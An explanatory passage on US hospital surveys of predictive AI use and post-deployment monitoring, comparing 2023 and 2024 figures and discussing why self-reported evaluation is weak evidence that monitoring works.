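National surveys of hospitals come closer to measuring how common monitoring is. The American Hospital Association asks about predictive models in a technology supplement to its annual survey. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals for 2023. The federal health technology office published figures for 2024 in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025).

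| | 2023, Nong and colleagues | 2024, federal office |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that use predictive models | 65% | 71% |
| Users that evaluated accuracy | 61% | 82% |
| Users that evaluated bias | 44% | 74% |
| Users that evaluated or monitored models after introducing them | – | 79% |

Some published figures differ because they describe different groups. The 61% applies only to hospitals that use models. As a share of all hospitals, it is 0.65 × 61%, or about 40%. The equivalent figure for 2024 is about 58%.

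The rise in use looks real, since the federal office's figure for 2023 was 66%, almost the same as Nong and colleagues'. The apparent rise in evaluation is harder to interpret, because increases of 21 percentage points for accuracy and 30 for bias would be very large for one year, and the two analyses may have counted evaluation differently. Suppose 60 of 100 hospitals test most of their models and another 20 test only a few. Analysts who count only the first group will report 60%, while those who count both will report 80%, even though no hospital has changed its practice.

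Nong and colleagues' figures cover evaluation with the hospital's own data, the kind that could have revealed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model. A hospital that only reviews a vendor's accuracy figures may also say it has "evaluated" the model, but it has learned little about how well the model works for its own patients.

Local testing was more common in hospitals that developed their own models, belonged to a larger health system or had high profit margins. This supports the concern that poorer hospitals often lack the money and staff to test the models they buy.

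### What self-reported monitoring leaves out

Even a truthful survey answer may be weak evidence of whether monitoring works. The first Epic sepsis model looked accurate or useless at Michigan depending on which scores the researchers counted. A hospital that counted every score could truthfully report that it had tested the model's accuracy locally without having learned how little early warning the alerts gave.

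The 79% of users that evaluate or monitor their models after introducing them could include both a hospital that checks every week and one that checked once. The figure also doesn't show how many users found a problem or what they did about it.

AI companies' answers have the same weakness. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said it had developed incident response programmes and was continuing to improve them, but it didn't say how many incidents those programmes caught, how long detection took or how many they missed.

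Researchers could learn more by testing the monitoring itself. They could ask a random sample of hospitals for their latest evaluation and check how each one defined a correct alert. They could also add a known fault to a copy of a model that runs silently, so that no patient is at risk, and measure how long each hospital takes to notice. The survey answers would be good evidence of effective monitoring if hospitals that report monitoring found the fault in two weeks and the others took six months, but not if both groups took six months.
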